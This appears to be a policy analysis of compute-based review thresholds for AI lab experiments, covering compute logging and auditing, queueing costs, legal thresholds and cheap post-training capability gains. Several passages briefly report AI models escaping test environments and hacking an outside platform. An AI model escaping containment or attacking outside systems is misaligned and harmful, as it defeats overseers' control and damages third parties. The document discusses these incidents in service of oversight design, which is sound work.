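The parent model field should identify the actual weights, for example with a fingerprint calculated from the file. If it held only a name, copying and renaming a checkpoint would break the link to its ancestors. The scheduler should assign whole chips to jobs where it can. According to Erben and colleagues, current tools cannot measure each process's utilization separately when several share a chip.

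Purpose is the hardest field to fill in reliably. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want categories that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, even when a company has a reason to describe its work differently. In doubtful cases, they would rather label harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that advances capabilities. A review scheme could do the same when a run's purpose is in doubt. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which is sensible when the aim is to slow AI progress as a whole but would be a mistake for a reviewer worried about a small job with dangerous data.

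An estimate made before a run depends on plans that may change. A researcher might declare 5 × 10²² FLOP, see that the model is still improving when the run is due to end, and continue until the total passes 10²³. Another researcher, searching for the best training settings, might launch 200 jobs of 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP each. Each job would fall below the hypothetical laboratory's limit for unreviewed work, but together they would use 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to require review by the committee.

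The scheduler should keep a running total for each job and for each group of related jobs. When a total reaches the next threshold, the scheduler could save a checkpoint and pause the work until the researcher submits a new declaration. Pausing at the declared amount would be stricter, but it would interrupt many harmless jobs whose owners had guessed a little low.

After the run, the laboratory should compare the estimate with the log. If one team's jobs regularly use twice the declared compute, the team's calculations probably contain a bad assumption that the laboratory can correct. Finding honest mistakes is reason enough to make the comparison, though it may also reveal some deliberate misreporting.

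### Dean and Larsen's accounting design

With much the same records, a company could show outsiders how it uses its compute. Logging and labeling workloads, which Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026, are the first steps of a larger accounting system. The company would also publish its totals and have an outside auditor check them.

Besides research jobs, the log has separate entries for answering customers, for the company's own use of its models and for monitoring. An entry for a model in use would record which account used it, which model answered, how many tokens it processed and whether any of the output later went into training. If an AI system inside the company launched a research job, the entry for that system would link to the job. A laboratory could use these entries to find the compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data outside the training job itself.

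Dean and Larsen measure compute in chip-hours rather than FLOP. They convert different chips to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and propose that the company publish its conversion rates. This simplifies the accounting because nobody has to estimate utilization. For tiered review, the laboratory would have to convert the hours to FLOP. At 40% utilization, 10²³ FLOP is about 69,000 H100-hours.

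The company would also estimate its idle compute, such as spare chips, equipment under repair and new racks not yet in use. In the proposal's example, idle chips account for 7% of the total and capabilities research for 64%. Without an idle category, a company could not show whether chips missing from the log were switched off or running unrecorded work.

The company would publish its figures perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear where a false statement would have consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later using financial disclosures or a dedicated law.

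Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor must establish that the logged compute matches the published allocation and that no compute is hidden outside the log. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* how an inspector might check for hidden compute. The inspector would verify the records of what the chips had done, in part by rerunning some of the declared jobs. The data center would then have to show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a prohibited training run.

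The technical tools for checking workloads in this way are not yet ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert. A laboratory checking its own staff has an easier task because it controls the scheduler and can read the code.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. This estimate is for a proposed system, not a working one. They also say that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

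A 6% error would not hide a cut in a company's capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 20%, but it could easily hide a single unreviewed experiment. The 16,000 chips in the earlier example performed 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days. If the error applied to that total, it would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 20 times the hypothetical laboratory's threshold for committee approval. To rule out one hidden job of 10²³ FLOP at the same utilization, the log would have to account for all but 0.3% of the chip-hours.

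## Where to set the thresholds

The earlier rule for deciding whether a review is worthwhile treated its burden as a single cost. Waiting for a review can cost more than the review itself, so a laboratory choosing a threshold should count the two separately. A review is worth having when

p × H × d > r + w

As before, *p* is the chance of serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *d* is the share of the harm that a review would prevent.

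### A worked case

Suppose a team wants to fine-tune a strong model for two weeks. All the numbers in this example are invented. The chance of serious harm is one in 10,000, the harm would cost $1 billion, and a review would prevent 30% of it. The expected benefit of a review is therefore $30,000. The review takes ten hours of staff time at $200 an hour, or $2,000. It also delays the team by half a week, which costs $10,000 at $20,000 a week. The benefit exceeds the total cost of $12,000, so the laboratory should review the job. If the chance of harm were one in 100,000, the benefit would be only $3,000 and the review would not be worthwhile. The benefit equals the cost when the chance of harm is one in 25,000.

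A laboratory can estimate the two costs fairly well from its own records, but it knows much less about the other three quantities. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A laboratory can't turn that count into a probability without knowing how many experiments the companies ran, which they do not publish. The incidents may also be a poor guide to a billion-dollar harm, which could have quite different causes.

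The share of harm that review prevents is probably the easiest of the three to study. A laboratory could plant a few dangerous proposals among the harmless ones and count how many the reviewers stop. The DORA surveys found no link between outside approval and fewer software failures, which is a reason not to assume that the share is large until someone runs this test.

Suppose the chance of harm could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 10,000, the harm from $100 million to $10 billion, and the share prevented from 10% to 50%. The expected benefit of reviewing the same job then ranges from $10 to $500,000. No formula can set a threshold from inputs this uncertain, but the rule can still show what a laboratory is assuming. For example, with the invented costs, harm and prevention rate, a laboratory that leaves such jobs unreviewed is assuming that fewer than one in 25,000 would do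 serious harm.

### How a small change can block the queue

The delay depends on how busy the reviewers are. In a simple queueing model, cases arrive at random, reviewers take them in order, and some take longer than others. The average time to clear review, including the review itself, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If reviewers can handle 20 cases a week and 18 arrive, the average wait is half a week. If 19.5 arrive, it is two weeks, so about 8% more work makes the average wait four times as long. This happens because reviewers can't save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one, and with little spare capacity they take a long time to clear a backlog.

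A small change in a threshold can have this effect. Suppose a laboratory runs jobs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP and starts six jobs a week in each tenfold size range, so that 18 a week exceed 10²³ FLOP.

| Threshold for review (FLOP) | Cases a week | Average time to clear review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²³ | 16.2 | Under two days |
| 10²³ | 18 | Half a week |
| 5.6 × 10²² | 19.5 | Two weeks |
| 4 × 10²² | 20.4 | Grows without limit |

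The figures 10²³ and 4 × 10²² differ by a factor of 2.5, as do estimates that count chips at full speed and at 40% utilization. A laboratory that switched from the lower estimate to the higher one and kept the same threshold could overwhelm its committee without anyone deciding to review more work. The effect would be larger at a real laboratory if, as seems likely, it runs many more small jobs than large ones.

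The queue also changes the decision rule, because each new case delays the others. When arrivals rise from 18 to 19 a week, the average time per case doubles from half a week to a week. The 18 existing cases lose nine weeks in total and the new one waits a week, so at $20,000 a week the extra case costs $200,000 in delay. In the worked case, a review with an expected benefit of $30,000 looked worthwhile because the calculation included only the team's own wait.

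A laboratory in this position should usually add reviewers before it raises the threshold. At $2,000 a case, capacity for five more cases a week would cost about $10,000. With 19 cases arriving each week, it would reduce the average time from a week to a sixth of a week and avoid delays worth more than $300,000. Qualified reviewers may be hard to find, and they would have nothing to review about a quarter of the time, which a manager might see as waste.

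### Blocking the start or giving notice

Another way to reduce the delay is to let the job start as soon as the researcher notifies the reviewers, as NIH does for some low-risk work. In the worked case, if the harm is equally likely at any point in the two-week run, a review that finishes after half a week can prevent only three-quarters as much harm as one that blocks the start. Its expected benefit is $22,500 and its cost is $2,000, so its net benefit is $20,500, compared with $18,000 for the blocking review.

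Review with notice, in which the run starts before the review ends, is slightly better only because the reviewers are quick. If they took two weeks, neither arrangement would be worth its cost. The run would end before the review did, so review with notice would prevent none of the harm during the run, and blocking the start would cost $42,000 for a benefit of $30,000.

The choice also depends on when the harm would occur. If the main danger is that someone steals or misuses the finished model, reviewers who receive notice still have time to restrict access to it. An agent that can reach outside systems might do its damage in the first hour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A laboratory could reasonably accept notice for large but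 familiar training runs but require approval before tests in which an agent might escape.

### How three kinds of threshold age

A threshold can be a fixed number of operations, a fraction of the largest run so far, or an amount of effective compute, which adjusts for algorithmic efficiency. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite growth of four to five times a year in the training compute of frontier models. Suppose the largest run is now 10²⁷ FLOP and grows fourfold a year, while algorithms become six times as efficient each year. If all three thresholds start at 10²⁶ FLOP, then after one year the fixed threshold is still 10²⁶ FLOP, the fractional one has risen to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the effective-compute one has fallen to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of actual computation.

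| Kind of threshold | After two years (FLOP) | Effect on what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10²⁶ | More runs exceed it, while runs below it become more capable |
| One tenth of the largest run | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | Roughly the same number of runs, but models once covered drop out |
| Effective compute | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | The same level of capability, in many more runs |

A fixed threshold is the easiest to apply, because a developer can check a planned run against it years ahead. But it becomes too strict as computing gets cheaper and too loose as algorithms improve.

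A relative threshold keeps the reviewers' workload more stable. In the version Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator looks at the largest model every three months, and until the next update the rules apply to any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. This gives developers some certainty, but only if they know how much compute the largest model used, which its owner may want to keep secret. Also, if a company trained a model with ten times as much compute as any before it, the threshold would rise tenfold at the next update, and many other models could drop out of the rules despite being as dangerous as before.

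Kumar and Manning note that the choice of threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier. A threshold in effective compute suits concerns about a specific ability, but reviewers must measure how much algorithms have improved and then handle a rapidly growing number of cases. Even this threshold can become too strict if society's defenses improve.

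A laboratory can use two kinds of threshold at once, neither of which would depend on a number chosen years earlier. A threshold in effective compute could trigger a short set of automatic tests, which a computer can repeat thousands of times. A relative threshold could send the few largest runs to the committee, whose time is limited.

### How many models will cross them

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed various thresholds by 2028. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

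| Models counted | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All released by year's end, above 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All released by year's end, above 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| All released by year's end, above 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

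The first number in each cell is the median, and the range covers 90% of the simulations. The last row counts one year's models, while the others are running totals. The differences between successive years' medians suggest about 17 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and 34 in 2028. The relative threshold would catch about 15 in each of those years. The workload under the fixed threshold would therefore be similar in 2026 but roughly double by 2028.

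The steady count for the relative threshold largely follows from the simulation's design. The simulation sizes each year's models relative to the largest one and uses the same assumptions every year, so it was very unlikely to produce a strong trend. The actual count varied between 7 and 19 from 2020 to 2023.

The paper also checked its method against those four years and found that all the observed counts fell within the 90% ranges. It calls this considerable evidence for the forecasts, but its forecasting model was built with data from the same years. The data comes from a list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so the medians are more likely too low than too high.

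However, Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations. If other developers have done the same, the forecast for that threshold may be too high. These forecasts also exclude everything a company trains but does not release, so they do not predict how many experiments a laboratory would have to review.

### The dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), written mainly for the US federal government, proposes a lower one. It would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an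 independent evaluator.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposal would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. The money tests seem to be the main reason the list is short. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, which a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could easily afford, so the compute test mainly excludes rich companies that do other kinds of AI work.

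The spending test would also narrow a gap in California's law by covering well-funded start-ups with little revenue once they spent enough on research. It would still not cover a company that reproduced a dangerous model cheaply.

From the start, Californian legislators have tried to protect small companies. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an amendment that added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The final law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), raised the threshold to $500 million. Its findings call for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

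Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, defends compute thresholds on the same grounds. Regulators need a way to choose which models to test for dangerous abilities. If they test every model, start-ups will pay for thousands of unnecessary evaluations, while the largest companies can easily absorb the cost. Other filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release. The essay suggests setting a threshold just above the compute of existing models and raising it if the next generation turns out to be safe.

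This is a good way to detect a new ability when it first appears, provided the largest runs produce it, but not to track it afterwards, because other developers will soon reach it with less compute. Transformer acknowledges that this might be a reason to lower thresholds in the long run but leaves the question open. Anthropic's proposal is meant to address this problem, so the two positions are closer than the contrast between raising and lowering a threshold suggests.

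The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, argues that compute is the wrong standard. It finds no strong technical basis for the thresholds now in law. Developers can make a capable model cheaply by deriving it from a larger one, and much of the computation behind a reasoning model's answers happens after training. The article also cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, far more than the handful the threshold was meant to catch.

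The complaint about the number of models is the weaker part of this argument. The projection counts models, but California's heaviest duties fall on large developers, and two hundred models might come from only a dozen developers. The complaint about derived models is stronger. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would only partly address it, since fine-tuning or distillation can take far less compute.

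The Center for Data Innovation wants a federal definition based on dangerous capabilities and updated regularly. But Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that governments can hardly impose duties on training if developers learn only afterwards that the duties apply. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use compute only as a first filter, if at all.

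They also recommend matching the threshold to the purpose of the rule. Revenue or staff numbers suit a rule meant to spare small businesses, test results suit one meant to prevent misuse, and the number of users suits one meant to address large-scale disruption. Much of the dispute arises because people expect one number both to identify danger and to protect start-ups. Anthropic's combination of compute and money separates these tasks, though imperfectly. Bommasani and colleagues warn that tests based on a company's size can overlook small but influential developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

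A lower threshold would not correct every weakness in the laws. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, which Scott Wiener, the law's author, called a mistake. Anthropic's proposal might not cover a similar case either. The incidents it would require companies to report include loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody and involved no such deception might meet neither definition, whatever the model's training compute.

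California's government is considering rules that depend less on size. In November 2026 it recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Testing would begin before a company had a finished model, which would bring legal oversight closer to the review of experiments. The standards would also renew concerns about small companies, unless the requirements became stricter for riskier work.

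### Who may change a threshold

LawAI, a legal research institute, also favors compute thresholds. In comments on a draft of the California report, it called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy." It expects a law without updates to stop covering the systems legislators had in mind.

Improvements in algorithmic efficiency are a reason to review thresholds often. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a threshold meant to track a given capability would be six times too high after a year without a change. Quarterly updates would keep the error below a factor of about 1.6.

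California's process is much slower. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, starting by January 1, 2027. Only the legislature can change them, and a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after the governor signed SB 53. The California Legislature's vetoed *SB 1047* would have allowed faster updates, because a state agency would have revised the bill's definition of a covered model every year by regulation.

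The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of interested groups, and whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply. The department must also prefer definitions that are simple and that outsiders can verify. These criteria favor compute, and none directly addresses how well a measure tracks danger. The department also has a general duty to assess recent evidence, so it could still consider Anthropic's disclosure, although public comments closed six months before that disclosure.

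The European Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds without a new law, and the Act lists better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to risky models that the thresholds don't cover. Anthropic's proposal would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against too much discretion. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), a new Californian bill would limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving laboratories may use for AI that improves itself, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter.

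Frequent changes to thresholds also cause problems. A developer may plan a large run a year ahead, and a threshold change in the meantime could add duties it did not budget for. An agency that can change thresholds quickly can also raise them under pressure from industry. A reasonable compromise would be to announce updates on a fixed schedule, publish the reasons and apply the new value only to runs that start later.

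A laboratory can change its internal thresholds in an afternoon, so the main question is who has the authority to change them. Research managers will tend to want higher thresholds because reviews delay their work. The laboratory could let its safety staff lower a threshold immediately, but require evidence and the agreement of someone outside the research teams to raise one.

Good evidence for setting thresholds will be hard to get. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen jobs below the threshold and find no dangerous ones, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such jobs are dangerous. To be as confident that the share is below one in 25,000, the break-even chance in the worked case, they would have to check about 75,000 jobs and again find no dangerous ones. Sampling can show that a threshold is badly wrong, but when dangerous jobs are rare, the decision to raise a threshold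 will still depend mostly on judgment.

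## Large capability gains from little compute

A threshold on added compute sorts jobs correctly only if jobs that add little compute change a model's capabilities only slightly. Developers can greatly improve an existing model in at least four ways with much less compute than its pretraining took. They can train it further on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, train it on a stronger model's answers, give it tools and scaffolding, or let it do more computation on each task. The last two often need no training.

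All four start from a model that somebody has already trained with much more compute. If a committee reviewed that parent model, the need to review each small job that builds on it depends on how large the capability gains are and whether the committee could have foreseen them.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements. Ten extra points on a math test and ten on a knowledge test may not mean the same thing, so they asked how much more pretraining would have produced each improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores higher once it can use a web browser, and a model without the browser would need training compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is

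CEG = C′ / C

If the model with the browser does as well as a plain model trained with five times as much compute, the CEG is 5.

One example is Toolformer, a version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Pretraining had taken about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and the fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹, less than 0.1% as much. Toolformer beat GPT-3, whose training took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, on tests of facts, math and dates. A model without tools would therefore have needed more than 20 times GPT-J's compute to do as well. The tools made no significant difference on translation, so the compute-equivalent gain there was about 1.

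The CEG of 20 may be too high because, by later standards, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on too little text for its size. A better-designed model might have matched Toolformer with less compute than GPT-3. Even if the true CEG were 5, the extra pretraining would have taken about 6,000 times as much compute as the fine-tuning did.

| Technique | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use | CEG |
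|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and math text | About 10% | Unchanged | About 5 in science and math; over 67 on math tests alone |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 2.5% | Unchanged | About 10 |
| Toolformer | About 0.1% | Unchanged | About 1 to over 20 |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | None | About 80 times | Over 10 on a programming test |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | None | About 10 times | Over 9 on many tests |
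| Generating 100 answers and choosing one with a trained checker | About 0.05% | 200 times | Over 26 on a math test |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues could measure had a CEG above 5, and many had one above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of pretraining compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The estimates rely on data from other researchers' papers, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single one. The largest estimates are also hard to interpret. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, the CEG was above 3,900 on that task, but the training had no effect on many other language tests. The large gain mainly shows that pretraining is a poor way to teach a model to follow instructions.

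### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI made its first, o1, by using reinforcement learning on a general model, probably GPT-4o.

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, August 2025) estimates the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of reasoning training, which is how many times more pretraining compute would produce the same improvement. Epoch AI fitted a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's models, used it to estimate the compute needed to reach o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The CEG was about 9 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and models, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

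Some of the gain came from longer answers. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended thinking mode, and attributed about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to the extended thinking. The two gains multiply, so a tenfold total gain would be about 3.2-fold from each. The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked. The true share of unaffected work may be larger, because benchmarks overrepresent tasks with answers that are easy to check.

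Kaplan's December 2026 article shows more clearly how much capability comes after pretraining. It compares several models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The table gives the article's figures as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
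|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.026 lower than o3's. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2022 to early 2026, that difference equals more than a year of pretraining progress, yet GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper limit.

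Kaplan was arguing against OpenAI's proposal for common limits based partly on loss, and used an index that Anthropic calculates itself. But Epoch AI's public index ranks the same seven models in the same order. On that index, o3 is about 18 points above the first GPT-4o, released 11 months earlier. According to a separate analysis by Epoch AI, non-reasoning models have improved by about 6 points a year. At that rate, the same gain would have taken them about three years.

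A review scheme that sorted models by loss would therefore put GPT-4o and o3 in the same tier and GPT-4.5 in a higher one. Developers can also shift the loss figure by changing the training recipe or the test format, which oaoage lists among Kaplan's objections. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarizes another of Kaplan's objections, that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

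The loss figures also affect how to measure CEG. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* defines it by loss, so a CEG of 2 means reaching the same loss with half the compute. By that definition, turning GPT-4o into o3 produced almost no gain. A laboratory therefore needs tests of ability to detect gains from reinforcement learning.

The figures above leave out the compute used after pretraining, so they don't show that the gains took little compute. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours of further training and data generation for R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. That is about 5% of the 2.8 million chip-hours it used to train the base model, V3. Some developers have since used far more. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold for its Composer 1.5 model,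 and used more compute on it than on pretraining the base model. Digital Applied also claims that post-training now takes more compute than pretraining at frontier laboratories generally, but Cursor's disclosure is weak evidence for that.

Reinforcement learning on that scale would cross a compute threshold if the laboratory counted it toward the total. Even then, total training compute could rank models in the wrong order of capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis that found GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-4.5 scores 137.

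Small reinforcement-learning jobs are limited mainly by how little a model learns from each attempt. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which o3 completed half the time. One attempt might take a million tokens, and learning only whether it succeeded gives the model at most one bit of information. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters would use 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on the attempt. The hypothetical laboratory's limit of 10²¹ FLOP for unreviewed work would allow at most 5,000 such attempts, even before counting the compute needed to train on them. If each attempt took 1,000 tokens, the limit would allow a thousand times as many. A small job is therefore more likely to improve short, easily checked skills than the ability to carry out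 long projects.

### Distillation

Distillation avoids much of this inefficiency. The teacher model generates full solutions, and the student model learns from every token instead of from one result at the end.

DeepSeek released six distilled models along with R1. It made them by fine-tuning open-weight Qwen and Llama models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples it had assembled, most of them step-by-step solutions. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school math contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same 32-billion-parameter base model, the resulting model solved only 47%. Even the smallest distilled model solved 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's score.

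If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on each one twice, training the 32-billion-parameter student took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The hypothetical laboratory would send that job to its middle tier. Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain the original Qwen model, more than 2,000 times as much.

The s1 experiment, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in the same month, would not have needed any review. The researchers chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for their quality, difficulty and variety. They got a worked solution to each from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Even if the chips ran at full speed, that is only about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, an eighth of the compute for the one-day ablation in the earlier example.

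The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The contest has only 30 problems, so the second gain was only two more correct answers, and the first, from eight to 15, is harder to attribute to luck. Training on all 59,000 examples took more than 50 times as much compute and produced only one more correct answer. This suggests that the original Qwen model already had most of the necessary mathematical knowledge and that the examples mainly taught it to reason at length.

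Later methods have made distillation more efficient. In May 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team compared two ways of improving an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and brought the model's AIME score to 67.6%. The other method was a form of distillation in which the model generated its own solutions and was trained using the probability a teacher model assigned to each token. It took 1,800 chip-hours and brought the score to 74.4%.

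The teacher model's owner may not have agreed to this use of its outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models.

### Scaffolding and tools

Scaffolding is programmed rather than trained, so it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A typical scaffold prompts the model to divide a task into steps, runs the code the model writes, keeps notes, and returns any error messages so the model can try again. Some forms of tool use also need a little fine-tuning, as in Toolformer.

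The LATS scaffold tries several approaches to a problem and uses the results of each to decide which to continue. GPT-3.5 with LATS did better on a programming test than GPT-4 with a simple prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took ten times as much compute as training GPT-3.5, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was more than 10. They got a CEG of about 400 on a question-answering test, but based it on a curve with only two data points.

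The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is meaningless when the model alone could not do the task. In 2023 researchers connected GPT-4 to a web search, equipment manuals and a laboratory robot, and the system planned and carried out chemical syntheses. No amount of extra pretraining would let a model that only outputs text move liquids between test tubes. Reviewers should worry especially about such cases, which a table of CEGs leaves out.

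Scaffolds may matter less for models that have already learned to work as agents. In February 2026 METR reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did no better on its long tasks with their developers' own coding tools than with METR's simpler scaffolds. An August 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's page said that many groups of agents depended on elaborate prompts, and predicted that developers would replace these by training models to work together. If so, some of the gain from scaffolding will move into reinforcement learning, where it can at least show up in a compute count. New tools will still give models access to things they could not reach before.

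### More computation on each task

A model can use more inference compute by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts. Others had observed that accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of this compute, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives that pattern. If a tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points, raising accuracy from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times as much compute.

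Repeated attempts can be more productive when someone can recognize a success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With *q* at 2%, 100 attempts give about an 87% chance of at least one success. At 50,000 tokens an attempt, a model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 10¹⁸ FLOP for all 100, a thousandth of the hypothetical laboratory's limit. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. The same number of attempts may also add much more risk in hacking than in pathogen design, because a hacker can quickly test whether an attack on a program works, while someone designing a pathogen would need a laboratory to check each design.

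*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the main legal thresholds count only training compute and attach no duties to inference. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough repeated sampling or longer reasoning, but gives no measurement for that hundredfold reduction. Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet implies only about a threefold gain from thinking, which used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The hundredfold figure may be right for some tasks whose answers are easy to check, but it is a poor general rule.

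A threshold on total inference compute would not help much either, because most of that compute serves ordinary customers. A laboratory would learn more from recording how much compute a model uses on each task. If the committee tested a model with one attempt at each dangerous task, an experiment that allows 1,000 attempts goes beyond what the committee examined, even though the model is the same.

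### When the parent's review is enough

Recent experiments support the objection that these gains depend on a strong parent model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers pretrained models on human chess games and then improved them with reinforcement learning. The loss after pretraining predicted final performance, and models with more pretraining gained more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

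*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by examining a model's internal features. A short period of reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to format its answers and use abilities it already had. About 86% of the change in its internal features occurred in the first 50 steps. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps, the model's accuracy under lenient grading rose from 30% to 41%, so longer training did add some reasoning ability.

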